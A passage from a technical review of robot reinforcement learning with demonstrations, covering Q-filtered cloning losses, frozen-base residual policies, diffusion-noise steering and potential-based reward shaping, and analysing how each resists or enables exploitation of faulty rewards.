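where ã is the action the pretrained policy proposes and β sets the strength of the pull towards it. On the cable task, Xu and colleagues removed the parts of their method one at a time. Setting β to zero caused the largest single drop in performance, even though the buffer still held the pretrained policy's attempts. This agrees with Nair and colleagues' finding that replay can't do the work of an explicit pull.

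Even with demonstrations in its training data, the policy could still learn new behaviour. Half of the trained policy's insertions were faster than every human demonstration, and it learned to press and wiggle a stuck connector, which no demonstrator had done. The new behaviour was useful here, but a policy could also learn useless behaviour if its reward favoured it.

### When the robot supplies its own demonstrations

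In some systems, the demonstrations don't all come from people. Luo and Li (2020), in *Dynamic Experience Replay*, trained simulated arms on two assembly tasks and copied the arms' successful attempts into the part of the buffer reserved for demonstrations. On the peg-in-hole task, this nearly doubled the speed of learning, even without human demonstrations. When the reserved space filled up, the system deleted the oldest steps first, so any human demonstrations would be the first to go.

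*Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026) trains physical robots with a demonstration buffer that supplies half of every batch. The buffer holds human corrections and the robot's 20 fastest successful attempts. Faster successes replace slower ones as training goes on.

Storing the robot's fastest successful attempts as demonstrations is efficient if the test of success is right. If the robot can fool the test, the system will store exploits as demonstrations too. Choosing the fastest attempts could make this worse, since skipping part of a task is often quicker than doing it, and these exploits could push genuine successes out of the buffer. This is an inference from how the buffer works, and the developers don't report it happening. When a system's description mentions demonstrations, some of them may be the robot's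 own attempts rather than a person's.

### What follows for a faulty reward

Replaying demonstrations can help if the unwanted behaviour earns less reward than the demonstrated behaviour, because the critic learns to assign the demonstrated behaviour a higher value. This happened when DDPGfD learned to put the plug inside the socket.

When an unwanted behaviour earns more reward than the demonstrated one, replaying the demonstrations helps the critic learn, correctly, that the demonstrated behaviour earns less. In the boat race, for example, circling in the lagoon outscored human players. Recordings of human races would teach the critic what racing earns, but once the boat had found the lagoon, the critic would also learn that circling earns more, and the policy would switch to circling. The recordings might delay the discovery by sending the boat towards the finish early in training, but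 they would not make the policy return to racing afterwards.

A cloning loss pulls the policy back toward the demonstrated behaviour, at least in states that people have demonstrated, but the Q-filter can remove that loss. In the two-block task, an arm can earn the sparse reward without letting go of the upper block. Suppose 25 steps remain, and the demonstrator releases the block where the policy would keep holding it. Holding earns 1 at every step, a discounted total of about 19.8. If releasing the block knocks it off in 5 per cent of attempts, and the robot then earns nothing more, releasing is worth about 18.8. The critic rates holding higher, so the filter removes the cloning loss from the step that shows the arm letting go.

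The critic in this example has estimated the faulty reward correctly, so the filter treats the demonstration as a poor one. A Q-filter can't distinguish a policy that has improved on its demonstrator from one that has found an exploit, because in both cases the critic assigns a higher value to the policy's action. It therefore tends to turn off the imitation loss in exactly the states where the reward and the demonstrator disagree. This follows from the formula, but no published experiment appears to have tested it by training a Q-filtered policy on a reward known to be faulty.

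One variant would give some protection. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) keeps the cloning loss unless the policy's action is better by a set margin:

Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s)) − ε|Q(s, π(s))|

With ε = 0.1, the threshold in the stacking example falls to about 17.8, so the arm would still learn to let go. If releasing the block failed in 20 per cent of attempts, its value would drop to about 15.9 and the filter would remove the loss again. A margin protects only against exploits that yield slightly more reward than the task.

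Even without the filter, the cloning loss applies only in recorded states, so it may not correct a boat already circling in the lagoon, because racing players may never have visited those states. A schedule like DAPG's would eventually remove the loss's influence in all states, without singling out those where the reward is wrong.

### Evidence on filters and critics

Existing tests of the Q-filter used rewards that their designers trusted. In Nair and colleagues' experiments, the filter sped up learning to stack three blocks but gave mixed results on taller towers. *SCAPE* (2021) notes that switching the cloning loss on and off can make training oscillate. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), every version with a Q-filter did worse than the proposed method, which reduces the cloning loss gradually. The researchers suggest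 that the abrupt switching may be responsible, and that the critic may misjudge actions early in training and so weaken the guidance too soon. If the second explanation is right, filters already remove the cloning loss by mistake even when the reward is sound.

The closest evidence on how a critic affects a good cloned policy comes from outside robotics. Dimitrov and Spigler (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL*, trained policies to choose drug doses for a simulated tumour. They cloned a hand-built controller that met a strict standard for a cure, keeping the tumour below a set size for 200 consecutive days, and the clone met it in all 30 trials. When they continued training with reinforcement learning, the success rate fell to zero within 1,000 updates, and the policy settled into holding the tumour stable without curing it. A penalty for moving away from the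 cloned policy did not prevent this at any of the three strengths they tried.

Dimitrov and Spigler then examined the critic along the path to a cure and found that, in 96 per cent of the states, it assigned a higher value to the failed policy's dose than to the controller's. They did not use a Q-filter, but one based on this critic would have dropped the cloning loss in nearly all of those states.

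The study doesn't show that a faulty reward caused the collapse. The reward included a bonus of 10,000 for a cure, and Dimitrov and Spigler attribute it to the critic's errors, though they accept that their evidence doesn't prove this. The ranking may not be an error, because Q(s,a) estimates the return from taking one action and then following the current policy. If that policy never completes a cure, one correct dose may be worth very little. A Q-filter makes the same one-step comparison, so it could reject a demonstrated strategy that works only if the policy follows it for many steps.

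### Scores that share the reward's faults

An exploit would have been hard to detect in most of these studies, because the researchers scored the trained policy with the same signal they had used to train it, or a similar one. Nair and colleagues used the positions of the blocks for both the reward and the success rate. Vecerik and colleagues plotted the shaping reward for every policy, including those trained on the sparse reward, but both rewards depend on where the plug is. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a person judged success during training and again in the final evaluation. A human judge can catch failures that a simple program would miss, but anything that misled the judge in training could also have raised the final score.

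The most informative observations came from looking at something other than the reward. Nair and colleagues noticed the unfinished four-block tower because they recorded complete towers as well as the step reward, and Rajeswaran and colleagues found the odd grips by watching the hands.

In *Self-Imitation Learning by Planning*, Luo, Kasaei and Schomaker (2021) trained a simulated arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. They reused Nair and colleagues' second buffer, cloning loss and Q-filter, but generated the demonstrations with a planning program that linked positions the arm had already visited. The program treated the path between neighbouring positions as clear, which was not always true. The method achieved the highest success rates in the comparison, up to 98.8 per cent, where success meant bringing the gripper close enough to the target. However, the arm also had more collisions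 than those trained by the other methods.

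## Experiments that add a learned correction to an imitated policy

A cloning loss pulls the policy towards demonstrated behaviour only in states that appear in the demonstrations, and a strong enough reward can outweigh it. With a residual policy, the demonstrations influence every action. Engineers first clone the demonstrations into a base policy and freeze it. Reinforcement learning then trains only a correction, which the robot adds to each of the base policy's actions. Engineers can also limit the size of the correction, but this doesn't guarantee that the robot won't exploit the reward.

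### How the correction works

The robot executes the sum of two actions:

a = a_base + a_res

*Residual Policy Learning* (2018) explains why ordinary reinforcement learning can train the correction. Because the base policy never changes, the algorithm can treat it as part of the environment, like friction or the weight of the arm. The correction is then the action the algorithm learns to choose, and training it doesn't require access to the base policy's internals. This is convenient with large cloned policies, which are often expensive or awkward to train further.

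A common way to limit the correction is

a_res = α tanh(u)

where u is the raw output of the residual network. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so no component of the correction can exceed α. Some systems use a softer limit, such as a penalty on large corrections.

The base policy outputs an action in every state, so keeping the corrected action close to the base's also works where a cloning loss has no data. But in states unlike any in the recordings, the base policy is extrapolating, so its action may differ from what a person would have done.

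### From written controllers to cloned policies

The earliest base policies were hand-designed controllers rather than policies learned from demonstrations. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018) describes a real robot arm that learned corrections to a conventional feedback controller during assembly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019), the base was a simple rule that moved the gripper towards the goal in proportion to the remaining distance, reaching it from 5 centimetres above in about ten steps. The researchers built on such a controller to speed up training and reduce unsafe exploration.

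*Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) replaced the hand-written controller with a base policy that was cloned from demonstrations and worked from camera images. Cloning lets the method be used for tasks that nobody knows how to write a controller for. However, a hand-written controller steers the robot back towards the goal from anywhere nearby, while a cloned policy learns to do this only if its demonstrations included such recoveries.

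### Precise tasks in simulation

In *Policy Decorator*, Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024) found that learning could fail if the size of the correction was unlimited. On tasks that need precise control, random corrections usually ruined the attempt, so a sparse reward gave the algorithm nothing to learn from. They therefore limited the correction to the range from −α to α and steadily raised the probability of adding it to the base policy's action from 0 to 1.

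With these restrictions, the corrected policies succeeded almost every time on simulated tasks such as inserting a peg and turning a tap, provided they were given the objects' exact positions. When Yuan and colleagues removed the restrictions on two of the tasks, the correction no longer improved the base policy enough.

They chose α, the limit on the correction's size, to help learning. Success rates were similar for α between 0.03 and 0.1 when stacking cubes, and between 0.1 and 0.5 when pushing a chair. They usually started with α close to the scale of the demonstrated actions. If each action is a small movement from the current position, a correction of that size can entirely cancel the imitated policy's movement. A limit that works well for training may therefore restrain the robot very little.

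The corrected policies kept the smooth motion of the imitated policies they were built on, whereas reinforcement learning alone tends to produce jerky motion. The reward didn't include smoothness, so this preference came from the demonstrations, as did the natural movements that Rajeswaran and colleagues noticed.

*From Imitation to Refinement* (Ankile, Simeonov and colleagues, 2024) addressed another weakness of cloned policies, which is that many plan a batch of actions and carry out several before observing the scene again. On most tasks, the base policy executed eight actions over 0.8 seconds between observations. The residual policy, ResiP, observed the scene and corrected the action at every step.

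ResiP started from 50 demonstrations per task and raised success at attaching a leg to a table top from 54 to 98 per cent, and success with a peg that had 0.2 millimetres of clearance from 5 to 99 per cent. More demonstrations alone didn't achieve this on the table leg, where a policy cloned from 100,000 recordings of an already trained robot levelled off at about 80 per cent.

When the parts could start up to 5 centimetres from their usual positions, instead of 1.5, ResiP succeeded in only 70 to 77 per cent of attempts on the furniture tasks. The base policy sometimes made errors too large for a local correction to fix.

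In *Improving Imitation Policies for Multi-Phase Tasks through Residual Learning Allocation*, Enwerem, Kemal and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in a simulated two-handed assembly task. They trained a correction only for the phase in which the robot lets go of the part. When attempts began at that phase, the correction raised completions from 128 to 174 out of 272. When attempts began at the start of the task, the base policy completed 50 of 288 and the corrected policy 47, with most attempts failing before the correction could act.

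Yet ResiP also learned a grasp that was not in its demonstrations. The demonstrators had always grasped the foot of a round table from above its centre, but when the centre was out of reach, the trained policy grasped the foot from the side. Small corrections can evidently add up to a different way of doing part of a task.

### ResFiT on a humanoid robot

ResiP learned with PPO, an on-policy algorithm that uses only attempts by the current policy. Training could take up to 500 million simulated steps, far more than a physical robot could perform. In *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025) developed ResFiT to learn from much less practice.

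ResFiT works as follows:

1. Engineers clone a base policy from demonstrations and freeze it.
2. The robot runs the base with random noise added to its actions, which fills the replay buffer with a first set of attempts.
3. Practice begins. At each step, the residual policy receives the robot's observation and the base's proposed action, and outputs a correction. The robot executes the sum and stores the result.
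4. For each update, the algorithm draws a half-and-half batch, as in RLPD.
5. It trains the critic on the whole executed action, using the target r + γQ(s′, a′_base + a′_res).
6. It adjusts the residual policy to raise Q(s, a_base + a_res).

The algorithm makes several updates for each step the robot takes, to reduce the practice the robot needs. It adds up the rewards of three steps before relying on the critic's estimate, which helps a sparse reward spread to earlier steps. To keep the critic stable and limit inflated estimates, it uses RLPD's layer normalisation and trains several critics, taking the lowest estimate from a random few of them.

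Neither update includes a penalty for departing from demonstrated behaviour. The frozen base and the limited size of the correction do all the anchoring.

In a simulated task where two arms put the lid on a box, ResFiT needed about 200,000 steps, compared with 40 million for a residual policy trained with PPO. On the hardest simulated task, putting a pod into a coffee machine, the base policy mattered more than the replayed demonstrations. Methods failed if they lacked a base policy that planned several actions ahead, while leaving the demonstrations out of the training batches seemed to make little difference.

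Ankile and colleagues then trained a real wheeled humanoid with two arms and two five-fingered hands. Each action set 29 joint positions. One task was to pick up a small woolly ball and put it in a box. The base policy had learned from about 1,000 demonstrations with four objects, but succeeded with this ball only 14 per cent of the time. After 134 practice attempts, or about 15 minutes of robot motion, success had risen to 64 per cent. The other task was to pass a soft package from one hand to the other. Success rose from 23 to 64 per cent after 343 attempts, or about 76 minutes.

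The reward was sparse. A person watched each attempt, marked it as a success or failure or let it time out, and then reset the scene.

For the final comparison, the researchers used a blind paired test. In each round they arranged the objects at random, randomly labelled the two policies A and B, and ran both from that same arrangement. They revealed which policy was which only afterwards. This guards against a judge who wants the new policy to win, and against changes in lighting or equipment between tests. As in Xu and colleagues' experiments, though, a mistaken idea of success could carry over from training to the final test.

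Ankile and colleagues call the frozen base policy an implicit safety constraint, because policies trained without it became faster but too aggressive for a real robot. They say the method's main limitation is that it can't discover strategies fundamentally different from those in the base. If both claims hold generally, a frozen base would block reward exploits that need a new strategy. But Ankile and colleagues don't report a measure of aggressiveness, and ResiP's side grasp suggests that "new strategy" is loosely defined.

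It is also unsettled whether a cloned policy is best used as a frozen base. *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead uses the cloned policy to suggest actions while a separate policy learns the whole task. In that paper's experiments, residual learning did well, but not as well as the paper's method. ResFiT outperformed that method on the harder tasks in the ResFiT paper's own comparison.

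### Adding human intervention

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) lets a person take over when the robot is about to fail. It trains the residual policy to copy the difference between the person's action and the base policy's, which is the correction the robot should have made. It also penalises the steps just before a takeover. These penalties total at most about 0.2 per attempt, compared with a reward of 10 for success, so the robot could gain little just by avoiding takeovers. Res-HIL penalises large corrections too, but sets no hard limit on them.

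The researchers tested it on a real arm with 20 demonstrations per task. After ten minutes of training, success ranged from 50 per cent on the lid task to 100 per cent on the easier peg task. The table gives the final success rates, in per cent. HIL-SERL also uses human takeovers but trains the whole policy, with no frozen base.

| Task | Cloned, 20 demos | Cloned, 100 demos | ResFiT, 100 demos | HIL-SERL | Res-HIL |
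|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, easy | 36 | 84 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Peg, hard | 28 | 60 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| Lid | 44 | 80 | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| Cable, two cameras | 46 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 88 |
| Cable, three cameras | 70 | 92 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The ResFiT column is surprising. A policy cloned from 100 demonstrations inserted the easy peg in 84 per cent of attempts, but after ResFiT trained a correction on top of such a policy, the success rate was 4 per cent. Iavorskaia and colleagues were running a rival method on their own robot, and ResFiT's developers might have got better results. Still, freezing the base policy only keeps its network intact, and a bad correction can ruin the robot's behaviour.

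In these studies, the lid task produced the closest thing to an exploit that an anchor might have prevented. The robot had to insert one edge of the lid and then the other, because pushing the lid straight through the opening could damage the parts. HIL-SERL followed this order in 84 per cent of attempts and pushed the lid straight through in the other 16 per cent, so it would have scored 100 per cent under a looser test of success. Res-HIL followed the order every time.

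This may have been reward exploitation, but the paper doesn't report whether pushing the lid through earned the reward during training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the frozen base, because Res-HIL also copies the person's corrections and penalises the steps that led to them.

Completion times also suggest how much the base constrained the learned policy. The discount factor was 0.97 with seven steps a second, so a success after two seconds was worth more than twice as much as one after six. HIL-SERL's correct lid insertions took 2.0 seconds on average, while Res-HIL's took 6.0, only slightly less than its base's 6.8. On the easy peg task, though, Res-HIL cut the time from 6.4 seconds to 2.7. How much the base limits speed seems to depend on the task.

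In *HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a person adds a correction to the base policy's action instead of taking over completely, and a scale factor between 0 and 1 limits the corrections. On three industrial tasks with aviation plugs, the two base policies tested succeeded in 50 to 80 per cent of attempts. After 40 to 90 minutes of training on a real arm, the success rate exceeded 90 per cent.

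People also decided when an attempt had succeeded. Liu and colleagues didn't trust a success classifier to do this because the camera view sometimes didn't show that a plug was only partly inserted. The gripper also blocked the robot's own view. The arm succeeded at the insertion task 93 per cent of the time with force sensing and 50 per cent without it.

### Whether a small correction is a safe one

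When each action is a movement relative to the gripper's current position, limiting each correction doesn't limit where the robot can end up. ResFiT's simulated single-arm tasks used actions of this kind, at 20 steps a second. At that rate, a correction of 5 millimetres per step, always in the same direction, would add up to 10 centimetres in a second and 1 metre in ten seconds.

That calculation assumes that the base does nothing to counteract the drift. If the base removes a fraction k of any deviation at each step, the deviation x changes according to

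x_next = (1 − k)x + δ

where δ is the correction. It then settles at δ/k. The written controller for industrial insertion had a vertical gain of 0.3. A base that removed 30 per cent of the deviation at each step would hold a gripper with 5-millimetre corrections to within about 17 millimetres of its path. With k = 0.01, the figure is half a metre.

For a cloned policy, k depends on whether the demonstrations included recoveries, rather than being set by a designer, and it may vary from one state to the next. It can even be negative if the base policy's errors grow as the robot leaves familiar states. The limit on the correction is therefore more dependable when the base is a hand-written controller than when it is a cloned policy, as in most current systems.

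Corrections cause drift less directly when commands are absolute, meaning that they specify a position instead of a movement, because the command can differ from the base policy's target by no more than the correction. ResiP used absolute commands, as did ResFiT on the humanoid. But a cloned base policy may set its next target just ahead of the gripper's current position, so a correction that moves the gripper also moves the next target. Small differences also matter during contact, because a stiff arm commanded to a point 5 millimetres inside a table will press hard on it.

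Liu and colleagues counted emergency stops, which the arm makes when it reaches a joint limit or meets too much force, during an hour of practice at inserting plugs. Residual learning set off 15 stops without human help and two with it. This was a single comparison on one task, but it suggests that building on a base policy wasn't enough to prevent these stops.

Developers use other safeguards alongside the correction limit. The humanoid had separate force limits and a program that prevented it from hitting itself. In the experiments by Enwerem and colleagues, one rule limited the correction, and another kept the joints within their range and the forearms clear of the torso. In their simpler docking task, the correction could be up to half the full range of the demonstrated actions.

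The base policy can also change between rounds of training. Ankile and colleagues suggest training it on the improved behaviour, so that the next correction has more room to change that behaviour. Each round would then start where the last one finished, so a limit on each correction would no longer limit the total change. *SPARR* (2026) keeps its base, a policy trained in simulation, frozen but changes its demonstration buffer. The buffer starts with successful attempts, and during practice SPARR adds any success that is faster than the median of those already there, so the buffer could also collect exploits.

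### Steering the base through its noise

A diffusion policy offers another way to change a robot's behaviour without retraining the base. It starts from a list of random numbers, called noise, and refines them step by step into an action. With a fixed refinement procedure, the same noise in the same situation always gives the same action. The method in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025), known as DSRL, trains a small second policy to choose the noise w:

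a = π_base(s, w)

As with residual learning, the algorithm treats the frozen base as part of the environment. *OGPO* (2026) describes a variant that also trains the second policy to copy the choices it made in successful attempts.

DSRL and a residual policy differ in which actions they let the robot take. ResiP's base policy for hanging up a mug sometimes used one peg of a rack and sometimes the other. DSRL could make it use the upper peg every time by choosing the noise, and this would be hard to do with a correction of a few millimetres. But if the gripper always arrives a few millimetres too low, whatever the noise, a residual policy can correct the error and DSRL can't.

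Su, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *RFS*, make the same distinction and combine the two methods in a policy that chooses the noise and adds a correction. On six simulated tasks with a multi-fingered hand, it succeeded at least 35 percentage points more often than methods that retrained the base's whole refinement process.

DSRL limits the robot to actions that its base policy can already produce. This helps against reward exploitation only if none of those actions leads to an exploit. In *CriticHack*, the starting policy already stacked the wrong object in some attempts. If the noise influenced which object it chose, steering could make this mistake more frequent, as ordinary reinforcement learning did. Adding a residual correction would make more exploits possible, as well as more useful behaviour.

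### Which exploits are within reach

None of these studies trained a policy on a deliberately faulty reward. What follows is therefore an inference from how the methods work.

Near misses are the easiest exploits to reach. A plug that is almost fully inserted may be a millimetre or two from success, well within the range of a small correction. If a camera-based reward scores the two positions the same, neither the frozen base policy nor the limit on the correction's size gives much protection. Residual learning works best on errors of this size, so it can also learn to make them if they earn a higher reward.

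A learned correction could indirectly make the robot keep hold of a stacked block. In ResiP, the gripper command runs from −1 for opening to 1 for closing, so a correction limited to 0.1 couldn't turn a clear command to open into a command to close. But the base policy opens the gripper only once the scene looks right for release, and a correction could hold the arm slightly short of that point. Nair and colleagues' stacking reward has a 5-centimetre tolerance, so a block held just above the tower would still count as stacked.

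A stricter test of success would remove this exploit. ResiP's reward and final evaluation depended on the relative position of the parts, so an arm that never let go could have passed both. Enwerem and colleagues required the hands to withdraw and the part to stay in place for two seconds.

A small limit on the correction may make exploits that need a large change of movement rare, but not impossible. For example, if the base policy lifts a Lego brick upright, the arm would have to turn its gripper a long way to flip the brick. With absolute commands, the limited correction couldn't do this unless the base policy's targets turned too. With relative commands, the rotation could build up over many steps, though random corrections might seldom produce it.

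Frozen base policies are more promising against local optima, because training starts close to success. Zhao, Haldar and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Touch begins where vision ends*. They trained a real arm with a distance reward, the kind that trapped Vecerik and colleagues' arm outside the socket, and a person added a reward for success at the end of each attempt. The base policy had learned from 32 demonstrations and already inserted the plug in seven of ten attempts. After 45 minutes of residual training, the arm succeeded in nine, and its success with a USB plug rose from four to nine.

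An arm trained for the same time without a base policy, but with demonstrations in its training batches, succeeded in three attempts with the plug and none with the USB plug. The success rates alone can't show whether the arm got stuck outside the sockets. Even if it did, the result isn't evidence about rewards that rank the wrong behaviour first, because inserting the plug earned the most reward in this experiment.

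The two-block task would be a suitable way to test this. Researchers could give a reward at every step for a block in the right place, whether or not the gripper still held it, and clone a base policy from demonstrations in which people always let go. They could then train residual policies at several values of α, with either relative or absolute commands, and count how often the arm released the block. If the limit protects against exploitation, the arm should let go less often as α grows.

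## Adding a bonus for resembling the demonstrations

Engineers can also use demonstrations in the reward. They keep the task reward and add a bonus for states or movements that resemble the recorded ones. The robot can still take any action. However, the simplest version of this bonus gives the robot a new way to exploit its reward.

### How a plain bonus fails

Suppose success gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and every step near a demonstrated state gives 0.05. A robot that follows the demonstrations and finishes at step 20 receives 20 × 0.05 + 1 = 2, while one that hovers just short of the goal for 100 steps receives 100 × 0.05 = 5. Discounting with γ = 0.98 brings the totals closer, to about 1.5 and 2.2, but hovering still gives more reward.

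Hovering yields more reward than finishing in this example because finishing the task ends the bonus, even though nothing is wrong with the demonstrations or the test for success. The incentives were much the same for the Lego arm that held its brick without stacking it. A bonus below 0.0125 a step would make finishing the better option here, but that threshold falls as attempts get longer, and a tiny bonus gives an untrained robot little guidance.

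In an early case, Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that they had rewarded an agent learning to ride a bicycle for riding towards a goal, without penalising it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), who quotes their account in lecture slides, reduces the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the last, which gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, one step forward and one step back give a total of −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, so an agent can accumulate reward indefinitely by going back and forth.

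### A bonus that cancels out

The agent profits from going back and forth because it gains when it advances and loses nothing extra when it retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to correct this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how closely the state resembles the demonstrations. The bonus for moving from s to the next state s′ is then

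F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen's example has no discounting, and the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Moving forward still earns an extra 3, but moving back now loses an extra 3. A round trip therefore loses 2, as it did without a bonus.

The same cancellation happens on any path. The potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign, when the robot enters, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the terms for an attempt of N steps:

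return with bonus = return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Only the terms for the first and last states are left. The robot doesn't choose where it starts, so Φ(s₀) doesn't affect how policies rank. If the last term is zero, the bonus leaves their ranking unchanged.

With the bonus, the correct value for the critic to estimate changes from Q(s,a) to Q(s,a) − Φ(s). The subtracted term is the same for every action available in a state, so the best action does not change.

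For the hovering robot, suppose Φ is 1 near the demonstrated states and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.98, the robot gains 0.98 when it arrives and loses 0.02 for each step it stays there.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, can change the best policy in some task unless the designer assumes more about how the task works. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potentials remain the only safe addition even when the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about the effects of actions.

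### When the guarantee applies

Grześ shows that the guarantee can fail because of how attempts end. In his example, an attempt can end in either of two states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The second is better, but with the bonus and γ = 0.98, entering the first yields 980 and entering the second about 110.

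His remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an attempt ends, even if it ends because time has run out. Engineers could easily overlook the time limit. Suppose there is no discounting, the starting state has a potential of 0, and states near the goal have a potential of 5. If engineers set the potential to zero on success but not at the time limit, a robot that hovers near the goal until time runs out keeps its 5, while a robot that finishes ends up with 1, so the original failure returns.

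The γ in the bonus must also equal the discount factor the robot learns with, as *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) points out. The potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving potentials from a vision-language model. That model's mistakes can slow learning, but they can't change which policy is best.

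However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that for several learning algorithms the bonus produces the same updates as starting the estimates Q(s,a) at the potential. The bonus therefore acts as an initial guess, which the robot's own experience gradually overrides. If the potential depended on straight-line distance to the bottom of a socket, an arm might still spend a long time pressing its plug against the outside.

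### Building the potential from demonstrations

In 2015, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, built a potential directly from recorded steps. They compared the robot's current state s with each demonstrated state s_d in which the demonstrator took the same action:

Φ(s,a) = max exp(−‖s − s_d‖² / 2σ)

The potential for an action is 1 in a state where the demonstrator took it and falls towards zero with distance from that state. If the demonstrator never took the action, the potential is zero. Brys and colleagues scaled every state variable to between 0 and 1 and chose σ by hand. At σ = 0.2, a state that differs from a demonstrated one by half the range of a single variable still has a potential of about 0.54, so each recorded step affects the potential over a wide range of states.

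This potential depends on the action as well as the state, which complicates the guarantee. Brys and colleagues cite a proof that such potentials preserve the order of policies, but *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* (2020) warns that they carry no guarantee. The formula suggests a way to reconcile the two. Shaping shifts the critic's estimates by Φ(s,a), which differs between actions, so the action with the highest estimate may be the wrong one. Adding Φ(s,a) back before choosing restores the original order of the actions. *D-Shape* (2022) avoids the problem by using the distance to a demonstrated state, regardless of the action.

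Brys and colleagues tested their method on two simulated tasks, averaging each result over 100 trials. In the first, the learner moved a cart to balance a pole. The demonstrator was a trained program that made 5 per cent of its moves at random. With one demonstration of 128 steps, the method learned much faster than reinforcement learning alone. It also beat HAT, which trains a classifier to imitate the demonstrator and then uses it to set the starting estimates. When the demonstrations were very long, HAT and plain imitation did better. Their classifier smoothed out the demonstrator's random moves, whereas the potential was built from every recorded move as if it were good.

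The second task was a version of the video game Super Mario, with demonstrators of very different skill:

| Demonstrator | Average points |
|---|---|
| Poorly trained program | 962 |
| Hand-written rule | 1,250 |
| Person | 1,924 |
| Well-trained program | 2,619 |

With each demonstrator, the method learned at least as well as the alternatives. Weak demonstrators did not limit the learner to their own level, as one would hope if demonstrations only provide a head start. In this game, though, Brys and colleagues used the potential only to set the starting estimates, because also adding the bonus gave worse results. They did not test the method on physical robots, and they trusted the rewards in both tasks.

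### Bonuses meant to change the best policy

Sometimes developers want demonstrations to influence the final behaviour, which a potential can't do. A reward for forward speed doesn't specify how to walk, and Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, note that reinforcement learning alone tends to produce peculiar gaits and needless arm movements. They trained simulated characters, including a model of the Atlas humanoid robot, on a weighted sum of a task reward and a reward for matching a recorded motion:

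imitation reward = 0.65 pose + 0.10 joint velocity + 0.15 hands and feet + 0.10 centre of mass

Each term is 1 for a perfect match and falls exponentially as the match gets worse. If one foot is 10 centimetres out of place, the hands-and-feet term drops to 0.67, which lowers the imitation reward by about 5 per cent.

The theorem does not cover this bonus, but the bonus is harder to exploit by hovering. The reward compares the character with the pose for that moment in the recording, so a character that stands still soon stops matching a moving one. The task rewards also continue after success. In one task the character had to strike a target, and after the strike it received the full task reward at every remaining step of the motion cycle, so it lost no reward by striking early.

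In most of the failures that Peng and colleagues describe, the character didn't learn the motion. When every attempt at a backflip began from standing, the character had to jump before it could be rewarded for rotating in the air. Until it could land, jumping earned less than staying on the ground. Like Popov and colleagues, they solved this by starting attempts partway through, in their case at random points in the recording. They also ended attempts when the character fell.

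Matching a recording moment by moment becomes awkward when a task needs several motions in an unpredictable order. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, replaced the comparison with a discriminator, a classifier that they trained to output 1 for short transitions from a collection of recordings and −1 for the character's own. The style reward is

r = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

where D is the discriminator's output. A transition that it can't place, with D = 0, earns 0.75. Peng and colleagues gave the style and task rewards a weight of 0.5 each on every task.

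With these weights, a character can earn 0.5 per step either by moving exactly like the recordings and ignoring the task, or by doing the task perfectly in a style that scores zero. The style reward therefore counts against an exploit that looks unusual, since the extra task reward has to make up for the lost style reward, but it gives no protection against an exploit that uses ordinary movements. The discriminator's inputs are the speed of the character's body, the angles and speeds of its joints, and the positions of its hands and feet. By design, they include nothing specific to the task, so that one collection of recordings can serve many tasks. When a character dribbles a football, for example, the inputs don't include the ball. A robot arm with this kind of discriminator could stack the wrong object and lose no style reward.

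The discriminator also introduces problems. It keeps changing as the character improves, and Peng and colleagues describe such training as highly unstable. They added a penalty on how sharply the discriminator's output changes around recorded motions, and found it crucial. Because the style reward is no longer tied to a clock, a character might also collect it by repeating a short stretch of familiar motion. The same risk arises when a discriminator supplies the whole reward.

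### Learning the bonus from successful attempts

Recent work has applied similar classifiers to robot arms, with the robot's own successes among the examples to follow. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train a classifier to distinguish steps from successful attempts and steps from failed ones. If f is its estimate that a step came from a success, the reward becomes

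r = r_task + λ log(f / (1 − f))

with the logarithm limited to between −20 and 20. With λ = 0.05, a step that the classifier rates at 0.9 earns an extra 0.11, and one that it rates at 0.1 loses 0.11. At the upper limit, a single step earns as much as success itself.

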